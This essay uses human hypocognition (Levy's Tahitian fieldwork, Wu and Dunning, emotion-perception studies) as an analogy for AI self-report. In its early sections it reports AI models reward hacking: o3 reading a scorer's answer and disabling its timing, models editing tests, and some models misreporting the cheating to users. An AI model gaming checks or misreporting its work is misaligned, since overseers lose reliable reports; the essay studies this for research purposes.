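# Hypocognition, alexithymia and emotional granularity as analogies for AI self-report

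## The claim that a missing concept hides a state from its owner

Hypocognition is the lack of concepts or words to recognise or describe an experience. The term comes from anthropology, where it describes emotions that a culture leaves largely unnamed. Psychologists study two related characteristics of individuals. Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, usually along with a tendency to focus on outward events. Emotional granularity, also called emotion differentiation, is how finely a person distinguishes between emotions of similar pleasantness. All three can serve as analogies for self-report in language models.

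The discussion began with a human case from Tahiti. The anthropologist Robert Levy, who introduced the term "hypocognition", observed that Tahitians who suffered a painful loss spoke of "sickness" or of "feeling strange" and not of grief. The psychologists Wu and Dunning (2018) retell his observation in *Hypocognition*. A bereaved man who tells his neighbours that he is ill plainly feels something, but he gives it the wrong name.

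METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The program skipped the computation. It searched the running test for the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled the scorer's timing mechanism. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), testers then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted.

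The claim linking the two cases is that a mind cannot notice a state it has no concept for. On this view, the bereaved man does not notice his grief because he has no concept of grief, and a model that had never read about AI systems cheating would be unable to tell anyone when it cheated. o3 has surely read a great deal about cheating, so its case shows only what a model with the concept does. Developers could build a model without the concept by data filtering, removing chosen kinds of text before training. A later section describes such an experiment.

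### From having a state to regulating it

People who make the claim tend to use "notice" for several things at once. It helps to pull five of them apart.

1. Having the state. The man grieves; o3 produces a program that cheats.
2. Detecting it, or registering that something in oneself has changed. The man feels strange.
3. Identifying it, or getting right what it is. The man settles on illness, and goes wrong here.
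4. Reporting it to someone else. He passes on the label he has, and o3 answers "no" when a tester asks.
5. Regulating it. The man might seek company instead of medicine, and a model might drop the cheating plan and write an honest program.

A wrong report can come from a failure at more than one of these points. When o3 answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, it may have misidentified what it had done, or it may have identified it correctly and answered falsely. Outsiders cannot tell which from the answer alone. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that the company trained to report its own shortcuts, and attributes most of its wrong confessions to honest confusion rather than an intent to mislead. If that is right, the model made those errors because it misidentified what it had done.

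A newer experiment comes close to measuring each step. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct program could pass all five. In one task, the specification required a palindrome checker to ignore case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 episodes, either by editing the test file or by making the program fit the bad test. In the reasoning text, where a model works through a task before it answers, the models recognised the conflict in 97% of those episodes and called their own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in 34%. They explained the conflict clearly to the user in the final report in 30%.

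These figures need some care because Ozer and Nti designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, two language models did the coding, and one of those two was among the models that had cheated. Recognising that a test contradicts a specification is also not quite the same as detecting something about oneself. Still, the differences between models are hard to explain by missing detection. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 both recognised the conflict in every episode in which they cheated, yet Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 84% of its reports and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. The models also needed no new concept to regulate their behaviour. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, the models did not cheat in any of 280 new episodes.

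The five steps also do not have to happen in order. The anthropologist Fox (2018), in *Expressions of Austronesian Thought and Emotions*, summarises Levy's later view that some feelings can be controlled by a culture "by not being known", which would mean they are regulated without being identified.

The remaining evidence concerns different steps in this sequence. Levy's fieldwork bears mostly on identification. Researchers dispute whether people with alexithymia fail to detect a feeling or detect it but cannot identify or describe it. Those who study emotional granularity examine whether finer identification leads to better regulation. Experiments on the inner workings of models bear on detection and identification, because the experimenters can know what state the model is in.

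### Concepts and words

A concept is a mental category that groups cases together, and a word is a label for it. People can have either without the other. Wu and Dunning mention "shoeburyness", the warmth felt when sitting in a chair that someone else has just left. Most readers will recognise the sensation but will never have met the word. A student who writes "I was meticulous when I fell off the cliff" has the word, perhaps from a thesaurus, but not the concept.

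Wu and Dunning count the lack of either a word or a concept as hypocognition, and they say explicitly that they make no claim about how language affects thought. A physician and a layperson who speak the same language can have different concepts of the same X-ray. Their definition is therefore broad, and a person's vocabulary does not establish which concepts they have. A Tahitian without a word for grief may or may not group his losses together in his mind.

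The same ambiguity affects any plan to remove a concept from a model. Deleting the word "cheating" from the training text would leave the stories about students with notes up their sleeves, and a model could probably form the concept from those.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Cannot notice" covers at least three different claims, and different observations would refute them.

The blindness version holds that people cannot notice a state at all without the concept for it. A single sound counterexample would refute it, such as someone who demonstrably lacks the concept and still registers that something has changed. The Tahitians seem to be such a case, provided that they really lacked the concept and that the loss caused the strange feeling. Wu and Dunning say that people who lack a concept still "experience something". Their statement that people in a hypocognitive state cannot recognise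 it can sound like the blindness version, but it refers to the gap in people's concepts. They compare this gap to red-green colour blindness, which many people have well into adulthood without finding out.

A weaker version of the claim, misnaming, is that people without the concept notice the state but misidentify it. Refuting it would require people who lack the concept but still identify the state correctly, for instance by telling grief apart from illness as reliably as people who have the concept. But if a concept is just a category that groups cases together, anyone who sorts the cases correctly has the concept, and misnaming becomes true by definition. Researchers can avoid this by testing for the concept outside the person's own case. They can check whether he recognises grief in a neighbour or in a story, and then separately whether he recognises it in himself. With a model, they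 can check whether it spots cheating in another model's transcript.

In the ease version, having the concept only makes noticing faster or more reliable. A training experiment could refute this if the half of a group taught the concept detected the state no sooner and no more often than the other half. Wu and Dunning cite evidence that points towards ease, though it concerns external things, not inner states. English speakers, who have one basic word for blue, were slower and less accurate at telling shades of blue apart than speakers of languages that have two. Novice physicians reported three fewer findings per lung X-ray than experienced ones. The X-ray result is weaker support than it looks, because years of practice give physicians much more than concepts.

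The three versions have different consequences for anyone overseeing AI systems. If the blindness version is true, a model that lacks a concept of its own misbehaviour would give no sign of it. If the misnaming version is true, the model's reports would contain something odd or mislabelled, which a person could follow up. If the ease version is true, asking more often or more directly might recover most of what the reports would otherwise miss.

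### Necessary and enough

All three versions concern what happens when the concept is missing. On the blindness version, a person needs the concept to detect the state, and on the misnaming version, they need it to identify the state. Much of the evidence people cite in this debate instead addresses whether having the concept is enough.

Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns*, which Wu and Dunning wrote for general readers, gives an example of hypocognition: the third of people with type 2 diabetes who do not know they have it. They notice blurred vision, a dry mouth and frequent urination, but do not connect them. Most of these people have presumably heard of diabetes, however, so they may have the concept but fail to apply it to themselves. If so, the case shows that having a concept is not enough to recognize the state in oneself, but leaves open whether it is necessary.

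The cheating models also have the relevant concept, since they all learned from text full of fraud, plagiarism and rigged tests. When such a model fails to report its cheating, the failure counts against the idea that having the concept is enough. It doesn't show whether the concept is necessary, because testing that requires a mind that lacks it. If that mind still detects the state, the concept is not necessary for detection. A failure to detect it could be due to the missing concept, but researchers would still have to rule out other explanations, such as a general weakness at describing itself.

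### How a language model comes to describe itself

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the piece that actually came next more probable. After "The patient complained of a sore", for example, "throat" should get a high probability. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text enables the model to continue almost any kind of writing, including people's descriptions of their own feelings.

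The second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then reinforce outputs that score well with human raters, other models or automatic checks such as software tests. This can lead to reward hacking because, as METR points out, this kind of training strengthens whatever strategy earns a high score, and cheating sometimes does. The second stage also affects how a model talks about itself. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of 115 models, addresses the concern that training distorts models' reports about their own states.

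A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states or tendencies, whether or not the statement depends on them. Often it seems not to. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it had written it. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Gemini most likely reproduced the way human writers describe their work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the same model can play a character that claims to be conscious or one that denies it.

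Reports about tendencies can also fail to match behaviour. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the honest option in all 200 written dilemmas about shortcuts and then cheated in 103 of 120 programming episodes.

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection only if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training included that answer. The model can give this answer without inspecting anything.

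### Linear probes and activation steering

To find out whether a report depends on a state, researchers need evidence of the state other than the report. While a model runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every piece of text. These lists are the model's internal activity, and researchers can apply two simple techniques to them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a state from a model's internal activity. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 transcripts in which a model cheats and 1,000 in which it works honestly. She records the activity *h* in each and fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w · h + b* is positive for cheating and negative for honest work. If the score also separates cheating from honest work in transcripts she held back, the activity carries information that distinguishes the two. This does not show that the model uses that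 information. The probe might also be detecting something that merely accompanies cheating, such as harder tasks.

Activation steering changes a model's activity instead of reading it. The researcher takes a direction *v*, such as the average activity on angry passages minus the average on calm ones, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs, so the activity *h* becomes *h + αv*. The model might then write a furious letter to a landlord when asked for a polite one. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that emotion concepts correspond to directions of this kind and that steering along them changes what a model writes.

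In concept injection, experimenters add a direction that stands for a concept to a model's activity and then ask the model about its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses this technique to test whether a report depends on the state it describes. Because the experimenters chose the concept, they know what a correct answer would be. No one has such an answer to check a grieving man's report against. To pass the test, the model must register that the concept is present in its own activity before or while it reports it. Writing about the concept is not enough, because the injection could have affected the text directly.

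## Hypocognition: the case that people overlook feelings they have no concept for

Robert Levy was a psychiatrist before he became an anthropologist. He trained in psychoanalysis and saw private patients for several years, then joined a research project in the Society Islands, the French Polynesian archipelago that includes Tahiti. He made a two-month pilot visit in 1961 and returned from July 1962 to June 1964. His book *Tahitians* (1973) introduced the idea of hypocognition, and his essay "Emotion, Knowing, and Culture" (1984) developed it. Most later arguments that people overlook feelings they have no concept for begin with this fieldwork.

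### What Levy heard and what he inferred

Levy spent much of his time in Piri, a remote village. The website Peaceful Societies (2006) summarises an account of his methods by Douglas Hollan, a former student. Levy became fluent in Tahitian, took part in village life, and held long, open-ended conversations with people he had come to know well. He separated questions about the culture, such as what a chief's duties are, from questions about the person, such as what being chief is like for a particular man. He also thought an interviewer could learn from people's faces, posture, hesitations, evasions and slips of the tongue.

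The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett writes that Tahitians felt ill, troubled, fatigued or unenthusiastic in situations that a Westerner would call sad, and that one broad Tahitian term, *pe'ape'a*, covered all of these. Her list is fuller than "sick" and "strange". swissmiss' blog post *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) quotes the passage from her book of the same name.

Levy inferred sadness from people's circumstances and how they carried themselves. A man who had lost someone was subdued and without energy, but he described himself as "tired" or "ill" and did not mention the loss. English speakers who call themselves sad are usually sad about something, whereas "tired" and "ill" don't imply that kind of cause. Besides lacking a word for sadness, the Tahitian description did not connect the man's feeling to his loss. Levy made that connection himself.

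He called feelings of this sort hypocognised, meaning that the culture provides only a vague, general scheme for them. He called a feeling hypercognised when the culture works it out in detail, and Fox reports that in Tahiti he put anger, shame and fear in this group. Tahitians spoke and theorised about anger a great deal. (Wu and Dunning use "hypercognition" differently, for the overuse of a familiar concept.)

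This contrast is Levy's best evidence. If his informants had said little about feelings in general, poor translation or reluctance to discuss private matters with a foreigner could have explained it. But they told the same interviewer plenty about anger and shame, so something about sadness in particular limited what they said.

Everyone in the example felt something and could describe it, so the fieldwork supports the claim that people misname feelings they have no concept for, not the claim that they overlook them.

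C. Jason Throop, a UCLA anthropologist who describes his approach as phenomenological (studying experience as people live it), argued in a 2005 essay on Levy that people still experience a hypocognised feeling as a sense of the uncanny. On this reading, hypocognition is less like blindness, because the person notices that something is off but cannot identify it. In principle, that person or a listener could follow it up.

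The Tahitian term *mo'emo'e*, which Wu and Dunning take from Levy's book, complicates this reading. It refers to a loneliness tinged with a "sense of the uncanny". If Tahitians had a word for that mixture, they had named at least this uncanny feeling. They may have been hypocognitive about sadness as English speakers categorize it, while having a concept for a closely related feeling.

It is also unclear how inaccurate the word "sick" was. Hooper's *Tahitian Folk Medicine* describes four kinds of sickness that Tahitians in the Leeward group of the Society Islands commonly distinguished: injury, true sickness, ghost sickness and retribution sickness. At least two of these differ greatly from what an English speaker means by being ill. A bereaved man who meant ghost sickness might have been connecting his condition with the dead after all. The claim that he misidentified grief as illness depends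 on which kind of sickness people meant, which the usual retellings do not report.

### What the popular versions add

In *Tahitians*, Levy recorded words for severe grief and for lamentation, but found no unambiguous terms for sadness, longing or loneliness. Most people meet a broader version of his claim, that Tahitians had no word for grief, as in Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don’t Have a Word For It?*

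The difference affects what we conclude the Tahitians lacked. Wu and Dunning write that they expressed no *long-term* grief, which fits Levy's narrower claim. On that account, a Tahitian could name the acute mourning after a death but had no clear category for the low mood that may follow for months, or for missing someone who has moved to another island. He could have extended the neighbouring concept of mourning to cover these feelings, so the question is why he used "sick" instead.

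Retellings also differ on whether Tahitians lack a word for sadness or a concept of it. In the passage that swissmiss quotes, Barrett writes that they have no concept of sadness, while Northeastern University's *What other cultures can teach us about forgiveness* says she wrote that they have no word for it. Levy's evidence from vocabulary supports the claim about words, but the claim about concepts would need a separate test of whether Tahitians recognise sadness in other people.

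The link to suicide is weaker still. According to Gizmodo, Levy found a high suicide rate in the islands and believed that the inability to express grief might be one reason for it, but the article gives no rate and cites no page of his book. Neither Fox nor Wu and Dunning mention suicide when they summarise his view, and Fox instead presents not knowing a feeling as one of the ways a culture keeps it under control. Without a figure and a passage from Levy, the suicide claim should not count as his finding. Even a high rate would not show that a missing word caused it, because societies differ in so many other ways.

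In the most embellished version online, Levy teaches the Tahitians a word for grief, and they then invent a ritual and recover. That would have tested whether people overlook feelings they have no concept for, but neither Fox's account of Levy nor Wu and Dunning's describes anything like it.

### Wu and Dunning's wider case

Wu and Dunning turned Levy's observation about one culture into a general claim about minds. The samples and results in their 2018 review article come from other researchers' studies.

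They explain this with schemas. A schema is an organised body of knowledge about a kind of thing, including the features by which a person recognises an instance and links to causes, consequences and suitable responses. Someone with a schema for stress knows the symptoms and some ways to reduce it, and has ideas about what causes it and what it may lead to. Someone who is hypocognitive about stress has few or none of these links. A schema for sadness would help the bereaved man connect his fatigue to his loss and perhaps lead him to seek company. Without it, he has to explain his symptoms with whatever else he knows.

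They expect three main deficits from this, in recognition, explanation and memory.

Physics novices asked to sort problems into groups put those with pulleys together and those with inclined planes together. Experts sort by the underlying principle, such as conservation of energy. The novices see every problem but group them by surface features. This is probably the closest parallel outside emotion to what Levy thought his informants were doing, since grief and illness also share surface features, such as heaviness, fatigue and lack of drive.

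Another study in the review gives less support to a strong version of the claim. Novice physicians who examined records of patients' vital functions spotted the key events as well as experts did, but they were worse at spotting secondary events and at telling meaningful readings from artefacts. Knowledge helped mainly with the subtle cases. If feelings work the same way, people who lack the relevant concept would overlook mild sadness more often than severe grief.

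People cannot explain an event with a concept they lack, so they use another one, and sometimes they still act well or answer correctly. Physicians in the early nineteenth century, who had no germ theory, blamed cholera on poisonous vapours that they could recognise by smell. The theory was wrong, but it led them to remove filth, which was largely the right thing to do. Wu and Dunning also cite interviews with 36 students about their answers to biology questions. Among those who did not know the concept that a question tested, 37% still reached the right answer through their own reasoning rather than blind guessing. Similarly, a Tahitian who mistakes his sadness for sickness may benefit if his relatives visit him.

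People who lack a concept for a feeling might notice it but forget what it was by the time someone asks. Chess novices recall positions from real games at about a quarter of the rate that experts do. The Pirahã of Amazonia, whose counting system goes "one, two, many", can see which of two bundles contains more objects but cannot recall which was larger once the bundles are out of sight. Levy's interviews could not rule out a similar failure of memory for feelings, which an interviewer asking later would mistake for a failure to notice.

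Nearly all of this evidence is about external things. The next table sorts some of it by what people had to judge and whether anyone could independently check their answers.

| Evidence in the review | What people judged | Result | Could anyone check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice and expert physicians | Records of patients' vital functions | Novices matched experts on key events, missed more secondary ones | Yes |
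| Chess novices and experts | Recall of positions | Novices recalled about a quarter as much | Yes |
| Readers and non-readers of Arabic | Whether two letters were identical | Non-readers were slower and less accurate | Yes |
| Berinmo (Papua New Guinea) and Himba (southern Africa) | Colours that English puts in separate categories | Poorer judgement and more confusion in memory | Yes |
| Pirahã | Which bundle was larger | Correct in view, not from memory | Yes |
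| Tahitians after a loss | Their own state | "Sick", "strange" | No |
| Americans in situations that evoke *amae* | Their own state | Pleasant feelings, possibly a sense of control | No |

*Amae* is the Japanese term for the pleasant feeling that arises when someone makes an unreasonable request and the other person indulges it. Scientific American's example is a husband who acts helpless so that his wife, who is in a hurry, will cook him breakfast. In research that Wu and Dunning cite, Americans in such situations also felt something positive, but their feeling could include a sense of control, whereas Japanese respondents felt closeness. This is better evidence than the Tahitian case in one respect, because the researchers could compare people with and without the concept in similar situations. But it doesn't show that the Americans felt *amae* and overlooked it, since they may have felt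 something else.

The rest of the review's evidence on emotion consists of claims about particular peoples: that the Ilongot of the Philippines and the Pintupi of Australia cannot "elucidate" guilt, that the Kaluli of Papua New Guinea and the Xhosa of South Africa fail to "articulate" depression, and that the Machiguenga of Peru lack a vocabulary for anxiety. These claims are about how people talk, so they leave open whether anyone in these societies has the feeling and fails to notice it.

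The outward studies in the table support the ease version, as do the results on shades of blue and lung X-rays. Applying this to feelings assumes that people recognise their own states much as a physician recognises a pattern on a chart. They may, but a chart stays the same while a novice misreads it, and it is not clear that a feeling does.

### Whether people can tell that a concept is missing

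Wu and Dunning argue that people cannot recognise their own hypocognition because they lack the knowledge they would need to spot it, much as Dunning had earlier argued about incompetence (the Dunning–Kruger effect). To notice that he has failed to recognise an instance of sadness, a man would have to recognise it as sadness. So he mistakes what he can conceive of for everything there is, which Wu and Dunning call the totality illusion.

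They illustrate it with a short story from a 1973 experiment. A man combs his hair, puts on a conservative tie, talks to his wife about a new washing machine, makes some phone calls, and is angry when his car will not start. Readers don't notice that anything is missing until they learn that the man is unemployed, which gives the tie and the phone calls a new meaning.

The story has a weakness as a demonstration, because every reader already has the concept of unemployment and lacked only a fact about the man. It shows that an account can feel complete when it isn't, but provides little evidence about concepts that people lack altogether.

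The argument proves less than Wu and Dunning need. It shows that a man without the concept of sadness cannot think "this is sadness, and I have failed to classify it", but he could still think "none of my words fit this". In their own Scientific American article, Wu and Dunning count as hypocognitive the moments of frustration when people are at a loss for words about how they feel, and people in those moments know that something is missing. The Tahitians' "strange" may have been the same kind of signal. But people probably cannot say which concept they lack.

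The man who settles on "sick" is more likely to be misled than the man who says "strange", because he has applied a concept he already had and no longer feels that anything is unexplained. Wu and Dunning call this hypercognition. Cardiologists, for example, diagnose heart disease more often than infectious disease specialists do, and those specialists diagnose more infections. Similarly, patients who often think of their own states as "winter blues" report seasonal affective disorder at a high rate, though the evidence that the disorder exists is mixed. Giving someone a concept can therefore lead to false reports as well as true ones.

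### Whether the concept helps to make the emotion

Levy, like Wu and Dunning, mostly writes as if a feeling exists whether or not the person has a concept that identifies it. Barrett and her colleagues reject this view and argue, in their constructionist theory of emotion, that concepts are part of what makes an emotion.

The theory starts with affect, a simple feeling that varies in valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is), as described in *What We Can Learn About Emotion by Talking With the Hadza* (Hoemann et al., 2023). The brain uses concepts built from past experience to interpret affect, together with the body's condition and the situation, and to work out what to do. This interpretation produces an emotion such as sadness or fear. After a funeral, someone with the concept of sadness may experience a low, unpleasant feeling as sadness, while someone else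 may experience it as fatigue or the start of a cold.

Wu and Dunning cite this theory in support of their case, and at first it seems to be the strongest support they could have. If concepts help to make emotions, then lacking a concept affects how an emotion forms, before the person can detect or report it.

In fact, the theory undercuts the claim that people *overlook* the feeling. If the theory is right and the Tahitian has no concept of sadness, then he has no hidden sadness to overlook. He feels an unpleasant, low-energy affect and has made it into sickness. His report that he feels sick may even be accurate, and a visitor who insisted that he was really sad would be mistaken. The missing concept has changed what he feels, and all he has overlooked is perhaps the connection with his loss.

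So Levy's case allows two readings. The man may be sad and misidentify his sadness, or he may have a different experience and identify it correctly. On either reading, he would say he feels "sick" or "strange" and would look subdued. More quotations from bereaved Tahitians would therefore not show which reading is right.

To tell whether people with no concept of sadness overlook the feeling or don't have it, researchers would need a mark of sadness that is present with or without the concept, such as a distinctive bodily pattern or behaviour. Constructionists doubt that emotions have such marks, but their theory risks being true by definition. If a feeling counts as sadness only when the person has interpreted it as sadness, then no observation of any Tahitian could reveal sadness without the concept. Constructionists can avoid this by predicting measurable differences, for instance that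 people without the concept seek company less after a loss, or recover differently.

On the constructionist reading, a person who lacks the concept for a state and doesn't report it may not be in that state. This matters for the wider argument about self-report because an overseer who gets no report would want to know whether the state is absent or unreported.

### How an observer could know

When an observer says that a man "was sad and did not know it," the man's own account counts against the claim, so the observer needs other evidence that he was sad.

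In *Indigenous Representations of Emotions*, Heelas (1983) shows how hard this is by re-examining the ethnographer Signe Howell's work on the Chewong, a small people of the Malaysian interior. Howell's list of Chewong words for inner states includes only about eight candidates for emotion or desire, among them words for angry, frightened, jealous, ashamed and proud, while Malays recognise some 230 terms for emotional states. The Chewong have no word for "think" or "feel" and talk about the liver instead. Howell translates "My liver is good" as "I am feeling fine", and a man described as having a tiny liver was very ashamed.

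Heelas asks where the feeling in these translations comes from. If the language has no word for "feel", then "my liver is good" might be a complete translation. The Chewong might be talking about conduct, and a tiny liver might mean that the man had been caught misbehaving in public. Heelas counts talk as being about emotion only if there is evidence that it brings inner experiences to the speaker's mind.

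Heelas reports Howell's reply, which is based on Chewong rules that forbid people to laugh uproariously, cry, shout or whistle, on pain of illness or other misfortune. She infers that emotions matter so much to the Chewong that they need close control, and that people must therefore be aware of them. Heelas answers that the rules forbid behaviour. A person who fails to offer food to a visitor breaks a rule and suffers dizziness, whether or not he felt greedy. Someone would see the ban on crying as a rule about feelings, rather than noise, only if they already believed that crying expresses a feeling.

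Levy's inference has the same problem as Howell's, because both relied on the situation to identify the feeling. Levy inferred a feeling that people did not mention, whereas Howell may have read feelings into words that were not about them. Inferring that a man is sad because he has lost someone assumes that people everywhere respond to loss with sadness, which is a large part of what the Tahitian case was meant to test.

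Levy's second source, the way people carried themselves, is better but ambiguous. A man who is grieving and a man who is ill can both look tired and move slowly. Sadness would be easier to distinguish from illness if the condition began with the loss, returned at reminders of it, eased when the absent person came home, and did not respond to medicine. A fieldworker who stays in a village for two years is well placed to observe such things. The familiar summaries of Levy's argument do not report this kind of evidence, so his readers have to rely a good deal on his judgement.

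Levy's fluency, the length of his stay and his clinical experience are reasons to trust that judgement. But his clinical experience could also have misled him, because psychoanalysts learn to look for feelings that their patients do not acknowledge. Wu and Dunning report that psychiatric clinicians diagnose depression more often than a standard assessment does, and they give this as an example of experts overusing the concepts of their profession. A psychiatrist who sees depression in tired Tahitians could be another example. Nothing shows that Levy made this mistake, but the theory built on his observation is a reason to check.

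According to Peaceful Societies, Levy also realised that people might be hiding things from him or shaping what they said, because he was a member of the village and not an anonymous doctor. A man who knew he was sad might prefer to tell a neighbour that he was unwell. His answer would then reflect a choice about what to report, rather than the lack of a concept for sadness.

Concept injection eases this problem for language models, some of which detect a change but misname it. Researchers have no equally precise method for people, but they can interfere with a person's access to an emotion word and test whether that person still recognises the emotion in a face. The correct answer does not depend on anyone's account of an inner state. These tests, and the anthropologist Alan Fiske's criticism of inferring emotions from vocabulary, are relevant to the part of the argument that Levy could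 not settle through fieldwork.

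## Whether recognising an emotion requires a word for it

The anthropologist Alan Fiske has a name for the mistake of reading a people's emotions off their vocabulary: the lexical fallacy. In *The Lexical Fallacy in Emotion Research* (2020), he argues that psychologists treat everyday words, usually English ones, as if each named a real psychological state. The argument goes roughly like this, with examples added:

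1. Everyday emotion words have no fixed meaning. An English speaker can "love" a spouse, a newborn and a football team, and these are probably not one feeling.
2. A word in one language rarely has an exact equivalent in another. English, for instance, has no single word for the feeling that Japanese speakers call *amae*.
3. A researcher who starts from English therefore ends up with a different list of emotions from one who starts from Japanese, and the words give no reason to prefer either list.
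4. So researchers should define an emotion by other means, such as what sets it off, how the body feels and what people then want to do. Only then can they ask who has it.

Fiske's main example is a feeling that he and his colleagues named *kama muta*, Sanskrit for "moved by love". People feel it when a bond with someone suddenly grows stronger, often with tears, goosebumps or warmth in the chest. A woman who weeps at the airport when her brother comes home might say that she was touched, or moved, or just happy. English has no single word for exactly these cases, so anyone who inferred emotions from vocabulary would conclude that English speakers don't feel *kama muta*.

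The criticism applies to both sides of the dispute about Tahiti. The lack of a Tahitian word for sadness does not show that Levy's informants never felt it. But Levy used an English category as his standard when he concluded that they were really sad, and "sad" may not pick out a natural kind of feeling any better than the Tahitian categories do.

Fiske's argument limits what we can infer from a dictionary. A word might still help someone recognise an emotion, and psychologists have tested this, mostly with photographs of faces. Lindquist and Gendron (2013) hold the constructionist view that concepts help to make emotions. They claim that language plays a "constitutive role" in perceiving them. Instances of anger vary a great deal, and on their account the word groups them into one category. Disa Sauter, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, argues that people perceive such categories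 without words.

### Angry and disgusted faces in Yucatec Maya

Yucatec Maya, a language spoken in Mexico, has no separate words for anger and disgust. *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories* (Sauter, Le Guen and Haun, 2011) compared Yucatec Maya speakers with German speakers on two tasks.

In the naming task, participants looked at photographs of emotional faces and said what each person was feeling. The Germans used different words for angry and disgusted faces, while the Maya speakers used the same words for both.

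The matching task needed no words. According to Medical Xpress' *Understanding emotions without language* (2011), participants saw a face that a computer had blended from two emotions. After it disappeared, they saw it again beside the same person's face with a slightly different blend, and had to pick the original.

The two faces always differed by the same physical amount, but some pairs crossed the boundary between two emotions. For example, one face might be 60% angry and 40% disgusted, and the other 40% angry and 60% disgusted. In a pair at 90% and 70% anger, both faces would be mainly angry. People who do better on the first kind of pair show what psychologists call categorical perception, meaning they perceive a smooth range as if it came in separate groups.

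Maya villagers and Germans both did better when the dominant emotion differed, and by an equivalent amount. The advantage was also equivalent whether or not the blended emotions had separate names. This second comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on the two groups being equally used to psychological tests.

So people can perceive a boundary between two expressions even if their language has no separate words for them. They might still have silently described the expressions in longer phrases. *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire* says that speakers often add modifiers to make distinctions for which they have no basic word. But it would be odd if improvised phrases gave exactly the same advantage as a pair of familiar words.

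We can infer much less about concepts from this result. *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?* (Sauter, 2018) gives "schadenfreude" as an example of a concept that many English speakers have before they learn the word. The Maya speakers may likewise have had two concepts but only one word for them.

People can also tell two expressions apart without knowing what either means. McCullough and Emmorey tested hearing non-signers on facial expressions that serve as grammar in American Sign Language. The non-signers also discriminated better across category boundaries than within them, although they presumably had no concept of the grammatical categories. If the shape of a face can produce this effect by itself, the Maya speakers' success shows that they saw a difference between the faces but only suggests that they recognised two emotions.

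Evidence from babies has a different limitation. Cong, Junge and colleagues (2019) tested 34 seven-month-olds on happy and fearful faces and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically*. But a baby could tell these faces apart by pleasantness alone, and constructionists already accept that people can perceive pleasantness without emotion concepts. The Maya study is a harder test of their theory because it used anger and disgust, which are both unpleasant.

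### What people lose when the word is out of reach

Constructionists start instead from the effect of providing emotion words. People tend to agree on which emotion a face shows when they are given a list of emotion words. Betz, Hoemann and Barrett (2019) report that agreement falls substantially, often to chance, when experimenters remove the words or otherwise limit access to emotion concepts.

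A list of words can also make people look better at recognising emotions than they are. Hoemann (2019) played Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and people in China and the United States, vocal sounds invented for six emotion categories from languages other than English. All three groups chose the intended sounds more often than chance. Since these categories are not universal, the format of the task must have helped.

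Sauter questions whether free labelling, in which people supply their own words for a face, measures perception. To label a face, a person has to see the expression, group it with others and find a word. If these are separate abilities, free labelling may measure only the last. The naming task alone, for example, would have suggested that the Maya speakers could not tell anger from disgust.

Semantic satiation avoids some of these problems. When someone repeats a word aloud about 30 times, its meaning briefly fades. *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception* describes supporting evidence from earlier brain recordings, in which 30 repetitions weakened an electrical response that tracks meaning. Experimenters can therefore make the word "anger" briefly less available to someone who knows it well, then show that person an angry face.

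*Language and the Perception of Emotion* (Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments on whether recognising an emotion depends on access to a word for it. In one, 53 students said an emotion word 3 or 30 times and then judged whether a face matched it. When the word matched, they took 1,306 milliseconds to respond after 3 repetitions and 1,362 after 30, about 4% longer. They were 94% accurate in both cases.

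The students in that experiment compared a face with a word, so a delay might only mean that the word was harder to use. In another experiment, forty students repeated an emotion word and then decided whether photographs of two different people showed the same emotion, a judgement that didn't include the word. They were again about 4% slower when they had repeated the relevant word 30 times. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, but this drop could be due to chance. In the remaining experiment, participants were under pressure to answer quickly, and satiation made them less accurate.

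The evidence that the effect depends on which word is repeated is weaker. If losing "anger" makes anger harder to see, repeating "anger" should slow judgements of angry faces more than repeating "fear" does. The test for that difference was not significant in either of the two experiments that measured response times. Lindquist and colleagues note that the delay was significant for relevant words and not for irrelevant ones, but this doesn't show that the two delays differ. They also suggest that satiating one emotion word may spread to related ones. That may be true, but it would make the effect of losing a word's meaning harder to distinguish from the general effect of repeating a word 30 times.

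Gendron, Lindquist and colleagues (2012), in *Emotion Words Shape Emotion Percepts*, addressed another objection, that satiation might disrupt only the silent labelling that follows perception. They used repetition priming, in which people respond faster to something they have recently seen. If satiating the word changes how a person first sees a face, the face should be less familiar when it reappears a moment later with the word available again.

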